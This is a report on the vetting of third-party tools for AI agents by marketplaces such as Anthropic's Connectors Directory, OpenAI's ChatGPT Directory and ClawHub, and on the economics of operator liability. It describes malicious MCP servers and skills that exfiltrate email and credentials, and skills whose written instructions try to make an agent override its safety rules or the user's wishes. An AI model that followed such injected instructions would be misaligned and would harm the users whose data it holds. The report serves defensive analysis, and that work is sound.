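# Who Pays to Vet the Tools Offered to AI Agents: The Incentives of Marketplace Operators

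## Agent tools, the marketplaces that list them, and what vetting means

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take a series of actions on a person's behalf, often with little supervision. Agents can write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency. A language model by itself only produces text. To read a mailbox or pay an invoice, an agent needs software that connects it to the mailbox or the bank, and much of that software comes from third parties.

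A tool is a third-party component that gives an agent new abilities or instructions. Users find tools in marketplaces, a loose term for open registries, curated directories and stores. A few of these tools steal passwords or copy private mail. Checking for them costs money, and the marketplace's operator may lose little when it misses one.

*How are AI Agents used?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the number of public tools for the dominant connection standard rose from around 5,000 to 177,000 in about a year. Tools that act on outside systems, rather than just reading or analysing, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads in 16 months. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Software development and IT still account for 90% of downloads, so the typical user is probably a programmer.

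### MCP servers, skills and plugins

The connection standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers functions or data to an agent through this protocol. It may run on the user's own machine or remotely, on the developer's. (MCP's documents use "tool" in a narrower sense, for each single function that a server offers, and AISI's 177,000 counts those functions rather than servers.)

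A skill is simpler. It is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, in which the developer explains in ordinary language how to do a task. The folder may also hold scripts and reference material. According to Agent Skills, the format's official site, agents load skills in three stages. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions. It then follows them, running the scripts if needed.

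A plugin is a bundle that can add several skills, MCP servers and helper agents in one installation, as Anthropic's *Install plugins* explains. Anthropic uses "connector" to mean a service that a user links to Claude through MCP.

### One tool from publication to use

To list a weather server, a stock example in the MCP documentation, a developer first uploads the program to a package registry such as npm, a public store of JavaScript code. The developer then submits a short metadata file to the MCP Registry, an open index that the Model Context Protocol project launched in preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The file gives the server's name, version and download location, so that "weather v1.2.0" points to the npm package weather-mcp. The developer must also prove control of the GitHub account or web domain contained in the server's name. The registry holds no code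 and scans none; the project's documentation leaves scanning to the package registries and downstream marketplaces.

Those marketplaces copy new entries from the registry, perhaps once an hour, and can add ratings or their own checks. A user finds the weather server in one of them and installs it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), part of the protocol's specification, defines how the agent then uses the server. The agent's software requests a list of functions from the server, which returns their names, written descriptions and expected inputs. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the function "get_weather" and the software sends the call. The server returns 72°F and partly cloudy, which the model uses in its answer.

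The package postmark-mcp also started out on npm. It let agents send mail through Postmark, an email service that had no part in making the package. Its developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025, according to *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a bulletin from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. Fifteen versions worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark says the clean versions served to build trust, though by ThaiCERT's dates the harmful version came only two days after the upload.

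The number of organisations affected is unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives an estimate of about 300 from Koi Security, the firm that exposed the package, which assumed that a fifth of those who downloaded the server were using it. That estimate is a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads the article reports, but the article also gives a total of 15,000 users.

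### What a harmful tool can do

The developer of postmark-mcp did not have to break into anything, because users had given the server access to their mail. Skills usually get more access than that, because their scripts run on the user's machine with all of the user's privileges and can open any file the user can. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) points out that for a personal agent such as OpenClaw, this includes login credentials, private code, files and connected services.

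Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills in isolated containers baited with fake keys, and confirmed 157 of them as malicious. One email skill blind-copied all messages to an attacker. A skill named math-calculator opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the user's machine. Flow Nexus, which offered to automate workflows, searched the folders where programmers keep their login keys and sent the credentials it found to an address disguised as an analytics service. Most of the 157 similarly fetched and ran outside code, typically to steal data. A smaller group targeted the agent itself with written instructions to override its safety rules or the user's wishes.

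User consent is a weak defence against any of this. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what skills do. Users accept a skill as a whole, and it can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Researchers at the security group Cato CTRL demonstrated this with a skill that offered to make GIFs but could also silently download and run ransomware.

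Not every harmful tool has a malicious author. The sources of harm that Liu, Wang and colleagues list also include careless developers and honest developers whose accounts or code an attacker has taken over. An operator that checks only who the developer is will miss both.

### Developer, operator, user and agent maker

Four parties are involved. The developer writes the tool and can change it. The operator runs the marketplace and decides what to list. The user, a person or a company, installs the tool and gives it access. The agent's maker supplies the program that reads the tool's descriptions and calls the tool, and so decides how often the agent asks for permission.

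Some marketplace operators also make agents. Anthropic makes Claude and runs the Connectors Directory, and a harmful connector there would reflect badly on Claude. The MCP Registry is a community project with no agent of its own to sell, although employees of Anthropic and GitHub help maintain it.

A marketplace operator controls only part of the supply of tools, even when it also makes the agent. According to Anthropic's *Connector verification*, a user who has a connector's web address can add it to Claude without going through the directory. A listing makes the connector easier to find and adds a label showing how much Anthropic has reviewed it, but does not change what the connector can do.

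### The stages of vetting

Vetting is everything an operator does to keep harmful tools out. In the order in which a tool meets them, the stages are:

1. An identity check. The developer proves control of an account or a domain. This stops one developer from publishing under another's verified name, and it gives no information about what the tool does.
2. An automated scan. Software searches the tool's code and text for suspicious patterns, such as a script that reads passwords and then contacts an unknown server.
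3. Human review. A person reads the tool, tries it out and compares what it does with what its developer promised.
4. Monitoring after listing. The operator scans new versions, watches for changes in behaviour and takes reports from users.
5. Removal. The operator delists the tool and, if it can, warns the people who installed it.

An open registry may do little more than check publishers' identities and remove some tools after listing them, and it will list almost anything. A curated directory uses an automated scan, a human reviewer or both to vet each tool before listing it.

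The last stage, removal, can leave installed copies of a tool running. After the developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm, the copies on users' machines kept forwarding mail, Koi researcher Idan Dardikman told Infosecurity Magazine. An operator that relies on removal therefore can't prevent the harm a tool does before it is removed, or all of the harm it does afterward.

### How agent tools differ from phone apps

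Phone app stores, which have vetted third-party software for years, are the obvious precedent. But agent tools differ from apps in ways that affect each of these stages.

Agent tools contain prose as well as code. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced 84% of the security problems in the malicious skills they studied to the SKILL.md file and under 9% to executable code. The 84% figure needs some care because a single actor produced more than half of those skills from templates, and because a SKILL.md file can contain commands as well as sentences. Attacks that work purely through instructions made up about a third of the total. That is still a large share, and a scanner built to read code cannot judge whether a paragraph of advice to an agent is honest.

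The tool can also change after approval. An app store holds the program it reviewed, even if the app loads content from its developer's server, but for a remote MCP server, a marketplace operator holds only an address. The MCP Registry freezes the metadata of each published version, according to Model Context Protocol's guidance for publishers, but the program at that address can still change. Anthropic warns users that developers can change a connector's functions at any time, and the protocol includes a standard message for announcing that the list of functions has changed. Skills are not much more stable, since many download code when they run. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) reports that attackers cloned existing skills and only later added code that steals credentials.

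Phone users choose which app to open, whereas MCP functions are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself based on the context. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. In practice, an agent selects a skill by its written description, and *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither the agent nor the user is likely to notice when the code departs from that description. The paper adds that reviewing tools one at a time can miss risks, because two skills that are harmless alone can do damage when the output of one feeds the other.

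Finally, the agent acts with authority that the user has delegated to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that browser extensions and phone apps run in a sandbox, which limits what they can touch, while MCP servers and skills can run code without that limit. Because the agent uses the user's own logins, its requests to a bank or mail service look like ordinary requests from the customer. AISI found that many of the new payment servers deal in cryptocurrency, where it may be impossible to reverse a transaction and recover the loss.

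### Platforms, externalities and judgment-proof developers

Three terms from economics recur in the argument over who should pay for vetting.

A tool marketplace is a two-sided platform, meaning that it serves two groups, developers and users, and each group values it more when the other is larger. Strict vetting may please users but drive off some developers, so the operator has to weigh these effects against each other.

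An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. The marketplace operator decides how much to vet tools, but when vetting fails, most of the loss falls on users and on people who never visited the marketplace, such as those who wrote to a user of postmark-mcp.

The size of this externality depends on the operator's share of harm, meaning the fraction of users' losses that the operator bears through lost business, refunds or damages. Suppose a harmful tool would cause $100,000 in losses to users, of which the operator would bear $5,000, a share of 5%. A review that would certainly catch the tool costs $20,000. That is far less than the harm it would prevent, but it would leave the operator $15,000 worse off. In general, an operator that considers only its own finances will pay for a check when it costs less than the harm it prevents multiplied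 by the operator's share.

A developer is judgment-proof if no court can make them pay, because they are anonymous, abroad or without assets. The threat of a lawsuit does not deter such a developer, and a victim who wins in court collects nothing. Verifying that a developer controls a GitHub account does not change this, since it establishes neither their legal name nor whether they could pay.

### Three positions and five questions

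Some people would leave vetting to marketplace operators, arguing that they already have enough reason to check tools because a marketplace known for harmful ones loses users. Others would make operators liable for the harm, or at least for the part that developers don't pay for, so that someone able to prevent users' losses has to pay for them. A third group would keep registries open to almost anyone who proves their identity, as the MCP Registry does, and let the companies and marketplaces that use the tools pay for the checks they want.

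People who hold these positions can agree on nearly everything above. They part on five questions:

1. What does review achieve when sales commissions pay for it, as in the phone app stores?
2. What does review achieve when the store charges no commission, as with browser extensions?
3. Can anyone screen agent tools at an affordable cost, given that part of the content is prose and that a tool may change the day after it passes?
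4. Who bears the loss under current law when a tool does harm and its developer cannot pay?
5. Does competition between marketplaces push operators to vet more, in order to win users, or less, in order to win developers?

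## What marketplaces check today and who pays for it

Three marketplace operators publish enough about their vetting to compare them closely. Anthropic runs the Connectors Directory. OpenAI runs the ChatGPT Directory, which offers plugins for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The non-profit behind the open-source agent OpenClaw runs ClawHub, which offers skills and plugins for OpenClaw. All three scan tools automatically before listing them. None earns a commission on an ordinary listing, so they have to fund vetting from other sources.

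### Checks before listing

When a developer submits a connector, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policies and, by default, lists it with the label "Community". Human reviewers review a connector only if Anthropic's automated assessment flags it as highly useful to Claude users. They test each of its functions, and if it passes, it gets a "Verified" checkmark.

This focuses reviewers' time on widely used connectors, which would do the most damage to Anthropic's and Claude's reputations if they proved harmful. But obscure connectors get only an automated scan, and an attacker who wants one company's email doesn't need a popular connector. Developers can't buy the closer review. In April 2026 Anthropic described a single process for everyone, with no expedited track. It has since introduced the two levels, but developers still can't apply for the higher one.

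OpenAI requires developers to verify their own identity or that of their business, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. This is a stronger check than proof of control over a GitHub account. It makes a developer easier to find after something goes wrong, but no more able to pay. Automated scans then check the plugin's description, skills and MCP server functions. Once the developer has fixed any errors that block submission, the plugin goes to a review team.

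For a plugin with an MCP server, the developer must also give the team a working test account, a video walkthrough and eight test cases. Five show the plugin doing its job, and three show requests it should not carry out. OpenAI's sample cases for a note-taking plugin include requests to transfer $100 and to delete all of the user's notes. The cases are a better check on quality than on honesty, because the developer writes them, and one who built a plugin to steal won't include a request that exposes the theft.

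ClawHub checked much less when it started. OpenClaw says attackers tried to publish skills containing known malware as soon as ClawHub launched. The Hacker News reported that in February 2026 OpenClaw began sending every skill to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. VirusTotal first compares the skill's digital fingerprint with those of known files. If it finds no earlier analysis, it uses a language model to summarize what the skill's instructions and scripts do. ClawHub approved skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. The scan ran after the developer had published the skill, so users could apparently find it before ClawHub had a verdict.

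By June 2026 OpenClaw had moved its check to before publication and added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA. SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions and for mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its behavior. An AI agent built on OpenAI's Codex now weighs the scanners' results and gives a verdict. Only 468 of 67,453 skills were flagged by all three of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and OpenClaw's own pattern-matching, a smaller overlap than OpenClaw had expected. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists a further scanner, from the Chinese company Tencent.

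People review some ClawHub listings, but they don't read every skill before it goes up. Users can report a skill, and a severe finding can put a listing or its publisher on hold until someone reviews the case, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*.

### Rules that save the cost of reading code

Some of the easiest protection comes from rules that a reviewer can apply without opening a file. Anthropic accepts an MCP server only if it calls the developer's own services, or services for which the developer may legitimately pass on requests. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service. Either rule would have excluded postmark-mcp, the package that copied users' email to its developer, even while its code was clean, because Postmark had nothing to do with it. But the rules also exclude an honest hobbyist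 who writes a connector for a company that hasn't made one.

Both companies also refuse tools that transfer money or cryptocurrency, although Anthropic allows written exceptions. This keeps some of the most dangerous tools out of the directories, but it doesn't stop people from using them. Claude users can still connect to a payment server by entering its address, and OpenAI lets companies connect private MCP servers without submitting them to the directory. People who want an agent to move their money therefore have to find tools that neither company has vetted.

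ClawHub, by contrast, allows some dangerous abilities under certain conditions. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bars tools that spend money without clear human approval, which implicitly allows tools that ask first. ClawHub's scanners accept broad access if the skill discloses it and needs it for its stated purpose.

Marketplaces also restrict the wording of tool descriptions. Anthropic rejects descriptions that tell Claude to call software the user didn't request, fetch instructions from elsewhere or promote a product. It also rejects hidden or encoded instructions. OpenAI bars function names such as "pick_me" and "best", along with any text that steers the model toward one plugin over another. Several of these rules protect rival developers as much as users.

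Developers must also mark each function as read-only or as capable of changing or deleting data. Claude can use these marks to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and it can run a read-only function without asking each time. A developer who falsely marks a function as read-only could remove one of the user's few chances to stop that function from running. OpenAI no longer makes developers justify their marks and relies on an automated review, which developers can appeal.

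### Checks after listing

OpenAI has the most detailed system for catching changes. It scans each published MCP server daily and compares the server's functions with the versions it has approved. If a changed description passes, it goes live without further review. If the scan flags the change, ChatGPT keeps using the old description while the developer fixes the problem or appeals. New functions stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them. To change a skill, the developer must upload a new version, which goes through its own checks and review.

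As OpenAI describes them, these scans are limited to what the server declares about itself. The line of code that made postmark-mcp harmful could have been added without changing any description, so a scan like this might have missed it.

Anthropic promises "both initial and ongoing reviews" in its directory policy but sets no schedule. ClawHub stores the skills themselves and keeps a permanent record of each new version, so its operator can rescan the files. In February 2026, OpenClaw said it would do so every day. Being able to rescan the files is an advantage over a directory that holds only a server's address, unless a skill downloads more code from somewhere else.

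### Who carries the loss by contract

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms put the cost of a tool's failure on other people. Under Anthropic's directory terms, a developer agrees to cover any claims and damages arising from the tool. Anthropic may test the tool at any time but is "not obligated to monitor" it. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* contain a similar developer promise and disclaimer, and cap what OpenAI could owe under the agreement at $100.

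A developer's promise to reimburse the operator, called an indemnity, is worth only as much as the developer can pay. Suppose a user loses $100,000 to a harmful connector and wins the full amount from the directory's operator. If a large software company wrote the connector, it would repay the operator, but if the developer had no assets to collect, the operator would bear the loss. Indemnities therefore protect operators best when the developer is an established company, and those developers are the least likely to steal passwords.

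OpenAI uses its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, to protect itself against that outcome. Under these terms, people use third-party apps at their own risk, and OpenAI isn't responsible for data once it has reached the app's developer. If courts upheld the terms in full, OpenAI's share of the harm would be limited to lost business.

ClawHub's users have little to rely on either. OpenClaw's *Skill format* puts every skill under the MIT-0 licence, which disclaims the author's liability, so the developer makes no promise to the user. OpenClaw says that it doesn't maintain or patch other people's code.

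### Where the money comes from

Anthropic does not charge for listings in its directory and says it never will. That promise would still allow a commission on sales, but the directory has few sales to take a commission on because Anthropic generally excludes tools that carry out financial transactions.

OpenAI lets plugins sell only physical goods, not subscriptions or other digital products, and buyers normally pay on the seller's own website. Developers may have to pay small fees for verification, and OpenAI reserves the right to introduce larger fees. Any commission would have to come from Instant Checkout, a test feature open to a few selected marketplaces. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) said the company was exploring other ways for developers to earn money, including digital goods, but OpenAI's guidelines still forbid selling them.

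Subscriptions and usage fees presumably pay for the reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, because useful tools help sell Claude and ChatGPT. If a human test cost $300, testing 10,000 submissions would cost $3 million, and the directory would earn nothing from them directly. A store that charges a commission could recover some of that cost from the tools that sell well. The lack of direct income may be why Anthropic scans everything but reserves its reviewers for the connectors that users value most.

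Both companies also pass some of the work to developers, who prepare the test accounts, sample data and documentation. A software company can easily spare a few days for this, but for someone giving a tool away, it may be the largest burden of being listed.

ClawHub has no subscription income and doesn't allow paid skills or revenue sharing. Its operator, a US non-profit foundation, runs on donated money, labour and computing. According to OpenClaw, the University of Michigan is the largest donor. OpenAI also gives money and helps pay for running models. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers who work on security and on ClawHub, and volunteers do much of the remaining work. The foundation's launch announcement named ten full-time staff, six of them engineers. ClawHub handles thousands of publishing events a day, and its scans use millions of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies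 charge) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Marketplace | Checks before listing | Human review | Checks after listing | Developer pays | Loss by contract | Money for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Connectors Directory | Automated scan | Only for connectors it finds highly useful | Ongoing reviews, no set schedule | No fee; test account and documentation | Developer covers claims against Anthropic | Probably subscriptions and usage fees |
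| OpenAI's ChatGPT Directory | Identity check and automated scans | Review team | Daily scans of MCP servers | Minor charges possible; test cases and video | User, at own risk; developer covers claims against OpenAI | Probably subscriptions and usage fees |
| ClawHub | Several scanners and an AI verdict | After reports or severe findings | Rescans and user reports | No fee | User; the skill's licence disclaims liability | Donations, partners' scanners and staff, volunteers |
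| MCP Registry | Control of an account or domain | None before listing | Some removals | No fee | User, unless the developer pays | Community maintainers, some employed by Anthropic and GitHub |

Donated vetting can be substantial, and ClawHub's scanning is more elaborate than many paid arrangements. But the operator doesn't fully control it. Tencent's scanner couldn't read compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejected every skill that contained one until Tencent shipped a fix. A donor can also withdraw, and the amount it gives doesn't depend on how much harm gets past the scanners.

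### Stores for business customers

Google and Microsoft run stores that sell or distribute agents, as well as the tools agents use, to companies. These customers pay for part of the vetting because their own IT staff do it.

Employees who want an agent from the Google Cloud Marketplace ask their IT administrator to buy it, and the administrator decides who may use it, according to Google Cloud. Sellers have to join Google's partner network and meet Google Cloud's listing requirements. Unlike the three directories above, the marketplace sells agents, and qualifying purchases can count toward what a customer has committed to spend with Google Cloud. Google therefore has a commercial interest in each agent sale as well as in the product it plugs into.

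Microsoft checks packages against its store policies before they appear in its Agent Store, and a customer's administrator then has to enable them, according to Tallyfy's *How to get your MCP server into Microsoft Copilot*, a guide from a workflow-software vendor. According to the guide, someone at the company can also bypass the store by adding an MCP server by its address, without submitting it to Microsoft. For agents that a company's own employees build, Microsoft's *MC1280557* (2026), a notice to customers, announced that from mid-May administrators must approve each agent before colleagues can find it in the store, and again after each update.

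OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* explains that administrators also control which third-party apps their colleagues can use in ChatGPT, so a large company can add a reviewer who works for the people at risk. Someone using an agent at home has only the operator's checks and whatever information about them is on the label.

### What the labels promise

Anthropic tells users that it has reviewed a Verified connector "for quality and security". Its checklist for developers describes the human part of this review as a functional test, in which reviewers confirm that each function works. Such a test can show that an email connector sends email, but it may not reveal that the server also sends a copy to someone else, particularly when the server runs on the developer's machines. Users could easily take the Verified checkmark to mean that the connector is safe to trust with a mailbox, although Anthropic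 warns them to watch even Verified connectors for unexpected changes.

The Community label is harder to misread. Before a user links a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth.

Google calls an agent "validated" when it has gone through validation to integrate with a customer's Google Cloud environment, so the label is about compatibility. The same page promises "trusted tech" and faster vendor reviews, which encourages busy buyers to rely on Google's check instead of doing some of their own.

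ClawHub's labels give more detail, and separate how much power a skill has from whether anything looks wrong with it. OpenClaw says a "Pass" doesn't replace the user's own judgment. But in June 2026, ClawHub's system rated 25,504 of the 67,453 skills (38%) suspicious and only 206 malicious. Users who see a warning on more than one skill in three will probably learn to ignore it.

OpenAI's position is the most awkward. It verifies the developer, scans the plugin, sends it to a review team and can remove it later. But in its service terms, OpenAI tells users that third-party apps are not "verified by OpenAI" and that it has no obligation to review them. Useful and popular plugins may also qualify for proactive suggestions in ChatGPT. A user who accepts a suggestion is likely to think OpenAI recommends the plugin, but under the terms the user bears the risk.

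## The case for leaving vetting to the operators

OpenAI tells users that it has no obligation to review plugins, but reviews them anyway. The foundation behind ClawHub earns nothing from its listings, yet it scans every skill. People who would leave vetting to operators take this as evidence that operators already have reasons to keep harmful tools out. If so, making operators liable would mostly add legal bills and caution.

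Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two American law professors, made this argument about products in general in 2010. As Lefouili and Madio (2022) summarise it in *The economics of platform liability*, when buyers can judge how risky a product is, a firm that sells unsafe ones loses business even if nobody sues it. Liability then adds only a little safety, and the resulting lawsuits and higher prices may cost more than that safety is worth.

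### Why an operator paid by developers would set a standard

*Platform-Intermediated Trade with Uncertain Quality* (Hermalin, 2016) shows why an operator may protect users even if it charges developers and lets users in free. The model covers any marketplace where outside sellers trade, from an app store to a farmers' market, so the sellers can be tool developers.

Each developer chooses how much to spend on quality, which can include safety. Quality costs some developers more than others. Once a tool exists, supplying another copy costs nothing. Users value quality but can't see it before they buy.

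If the operator sets no standard, a developer who spends money on quality can't charge more for the tool, because users can't tell the difference. So no developer spends anything on quality. Users expect this and pay only what a tool of the lowest quality is worth to them.

If the operator sets and enforces a minimum standard, developers still have no reason to exceed it, but users know that every tool meets it. Users therefore pay more, and more of them buy. Developers earn more, so the operator can raise its fee.

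One of Hermalin's examples, scaled here to dollars, illustrates the operator's gain. A developer faces 120 users, whose valuations of an unvetted tool range evenly from $0 to $90. At the best price, $45, 60 users buy and the developer earns $2,700, all of which the operator can take as a listing fee. If a standard makes the tool worth $30 more to every user, the best price rises to $60, and 80 users buy, for revenue of $4,800. Meeting the standard costs the least efficient developer $1,200, so the operator can charge a fee of $3,600. The operator makes $900 more from each developer, although it charges users nothing. A 75% commission instead of the fee would bring in the same $3,600.

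An operator that takes a commission can profit from setting a minimum standard, even when users can judge quality perfectly. A developer who pays commission bears the whole cost of an improvement but keeps only part of the extra revenue, and so invests too little in quality. A minimum standard corrects some of this underinvestment, and the operator earns commission on the higher sales.

Hermalin finds that an operator earns more by enforcing a minimum standard than by relying on developers' reputations. Reputation does raise quality, since users can avoid developers who have cheated them, but a flat listing fee undermines it. The fee takes so much of the weaker developers' profit that they have little left to lose by cheating. Some of them then supply worse tools than they would if users could see quality, however much they value future sales.

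The model requires a single marketplace, developers who don't compete with one another, simple fees, an operator that can enforce its standard on everyone at no cost, and no harm to anyone outside the marketplace. Agent tools meet few of these conditions. Users can connect to a server without going through any directory, and no scanner catches everything. A thief also differs from a developer who economises on quality, because the thief makes money from the harm itself.

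The operator's incentive also depends on whom it charges. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably fund their reviews from what users pay, and Hermalin shows that an operator charging only users can have a weaker incentive than one charging only developers. Suppose an improvement is worth $30 to every user, all of whom would have bought the tool anyway. If the developer raises the price by $30, users are no better off and won't pay more for access to the marketplace.

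Defenders of the operators fairly reply that many agent tools are free, so their developers can't raise the price to absorb the value of better safety. Users keep that value, and an operator that sells subscriptions can recover some of it from them. This argument is weaker for a connector to a service that charges its own subscription.

### What a subscription business stands to lose

Lefouili and Madio point out that a marketplace expecting repeat business has a reason to police its sellers, and that this reason may disappear when purchases are one-off. A subscription is a form of repeat business, and someone who loses money to a connector in Anthropic's directory can cancel Claude and tell colleagues to do the same.

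De Chiara, Ganuza and colleagues model this kind of pressure in *Platform Liability with Reputational Sanctions* (2024). In their basic model, nobody can sue the seller because it has no assets or is out of reach, so the model fits judgment-proof tool developers well. Users who suffer harm can punish the platform by staying away for a while or warning others. The platform can punish the seller by ranking its products lower or delisting them.

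The threat of losing a listing works if making the product safer costs the seller less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a product is certain to be defective, but the seller can cut the chance to 50% by investing $1,000. The seller will invest if the punishment for a defect costs more than $2,000. Losing a listing could easily cost an established software company that much. A thief who can come back under another name would lose much less, which is one reason for an operator to verify sellers' identities.

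Liability can weaken this pressure. Users who expect compensation have less reason to punish the platform, and they expect punishment to matter less to a platform that already faces lawsuits. If they stop punishing it, the platform may discipline its sellers less, and more defective products may reach users.

That result is awkward for supporters of liability, but De Chiara and colleagues still find that liability generally raises welfare, except where legal costs are sizable. Their model also assumes unusually well-prepared users, who know how the platform treats its sellers and commit in advance to punishing it even if that leaves them somewhat worse off. In practice, few people choosing a connector will have read the directory's policy.

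*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds that a platform free to divide liability between itself and its sellers will accept none, because accepting some would lead sellers to spend less on safety. This supports leaving responsibility with the developer, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts do.

The argument is less persuasive when the developer can't pay damages. Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier, two economists who favour some platform liability, emphasise this case. Zennyo finds that mandatory liability is less likely to help consumers when sellers are judgment-proof. But if the platform can invest in screening out such sellers, as it can by vetting, liability encourages it to do so, and the gains from the rule grow.

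### How large a share of the harm is enough

Vetting can be worth its cost to an operator that bears only part of the harm. The share it must bear depends on how much the vetting costs, as some illustrative figures show.

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 listings, and 200 of them are harmful, each causing $10,000 of loss. Human review costs $100 a listing, or $1 million in total, and catches 80% of the harmful tools. It prevents $1.6 million of loss, so it is worth doing. But an operator that bears 5% of the harm would spend $1 million to save itself only $80,000. It will pay for the review without being required to only if its share of the harm exceeds 62.5%, which is $1 million divided by $1.6 million.

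If an automated review costs $5 a listing and catches just as much, the bill falls to $50,000 and a share of 3.1% is enough. The operator with a 5% share now pays for the review voluntarily.

Lost subscriptions alone could easily cost the operator the smaller of these shares, but the larger would take a scandal. If a subscription is $20 a month and serving the customer costs nothing, each cancellation costs the operator $240 over a year. To lose 62.5% of a $10,000 harm, the operator would have to lose 26 subscribers for every harmful tool. To lose 3.1%, it would have to lose only two, such as one angry customer and a friend.

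Cheap scanning also weakens the case for having people review everything. Once the automated review has removed 160 harmful tools, 40 remain among 9,840 listings. If human reviewers caught 80% of those 40, they would prevent $320,000 of loss at a cost of $984,000.

| Review | Total cost | Loss prevented | Share of harm at which the operator would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of every listing | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 | 62.5% |
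| Automated review of every listing | $50,000 | $1,600,000 | 3.1% |
| Human review of every listing left after the automated review | $984,000 | $320,000 | None, since it costs more than it saves |

On these figures, even an operator that paid for all the harm would have people check only the listings where a missed problem would do the most damage, much as Anthropic has people check its most useful connectors.

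The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the scanner catches as many harmful tools as a person does. If it caught only 20% of them, it would prevent $400,000 of loss, and the operator would need a 12.5% share before it would pay $5 a listing. Human review of the remaining tools would again be worth its cost to society, but the operator with a 5% share would pay for neither the scanner nor the review.

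### What liability would cost

A liable operator owes damages for listing a harmful tool but seldom for removing a good one. Lefouili and Madio expect such an operator to remove lawful products in a grey area, especially if nobody is likely to sue over a wrongful removal. Suppose a scanner estimates a 5% chance that a free tool will cause a $10,000 loss. The operator faces $500 in expected damages and earns nothing from the listing, so it removes the tool. If the tool would have saved its users $5,000 worth of work, the removal costs them far more than the $500 in expected losses it prevents.

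If the foundation that runs ClawHub had to pay for every harmful skill it missed, it would be tempted to remove every skill its system rates suspicious. In June 2026, those made up 38% of the total.

Someone also has to pay for vetting and damages. In the earlier example, human review costs $100 a listing, and the 40 harmful tools it misses cause $400,000 in losses, or $40 a listing. An operator that was fully liable and passed on its costs would charge developers about $140 a listing. That would be a trivial expense for a software company, but not for a hobbyist giving a tool away. With the automated review, the charge would be $45, nearly all of it for damages.

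Higher fees can drive some developers out of a two-sided marketplace, making it less useful and causing some users to leave too. Lefouili and Madio note that this isn't inevitable. An operator that charges both groups can raise developers' fees and give users a discount, and users who dislike dangerous products may come in greater numbers once those products are gone.

Liability would make it harder for new marketplaces to start. An established operator has lawyers, money and years of data for training its scanners, while a newcomer has to acquire these before it earns anything. Lefouili and Madio therefore warn against applying the same rule to operators of every size. But if only large operators are liable, harmful products may move to small ones. Zennyo finds that even a rule confined to incumbents may deter entry.

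Lefouili and Madio expect some marketplaces to respond to liability by selling more products themselves, because they can inspect and control those. An agent maker could do the same by building its own connectors for email, calendars and payments and listing fewer from outsiders. Users might be safer, but they would depend more on one company, and independent developers would lose a way to reach them.

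Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2021), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, work out how liability could leave users with fewer new products. In their model, a single marketplace takes a commission from innovators, who develop new products, and from imitators, who sell cheaper copies, some of which infringe the innovators' rights. The marketplace looks for infringing copies and removes those it finds. Liability requires it to look harder than it would choose to.

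An innovator develops a product if the development cost is lower than the profit per user, multiplied by the number of users and by the fraction left after commission. Stricter screening raises the profit per user because fewer copies compete with the original, but it may reduce the number of users, because many of them liked the cheap copies. The commission may rise or fall. The marketplace will raise it if stricter screening makes the volume of trade less sensitive to the commission.

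Stricter screening can stop a product from being built if it comes with a higher commission. Suppose an innovator would make $10 from each of 1,000 users before paying a 20% commission, and so keep $8,000. Stricter screening raises the profit to $11 a user but cuts the number of users to 950. At the old commission the innovator would keep $8,360, which is more than before. If the commission rises to 30%, the innovator keeps only $7,315, and a product that costs $7,500 to develop is no longer worth making.

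Jeon and colleagues show that when liability reduces innovation, everyone loses, including the imitators and the marketplace. But they also identify conditions under which the commission falls and innovation rises, so liability can cause this harm but doesn't always.

The model also applies only loosely to dangerous tools. Its copies don't hurt buyers, who know what they are getting, and the paper leaves out harmful products. Removing a tool that steals passwords should attract users to a marketplace, which reverses one of the effects that reduce innovation. The model better fits an unofficial connector that works well but annoys the company whose service it uses. Most agent-tool directories also have no commission to raise, although Jeon and colleagues find that a fixed fee could go up or down too.

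### Where the operator's incentive weakens

All of this assumes that users know when a tool has harmed them. Someone whose password turns up for sale may have installed a dozen tools, and any of them, or none, could be the cause. If only one victim in ten traces the loss to the marketplace, an operator that would have borne 5% of the harm bears 0.5%, which is too little to justify even the $5 review.

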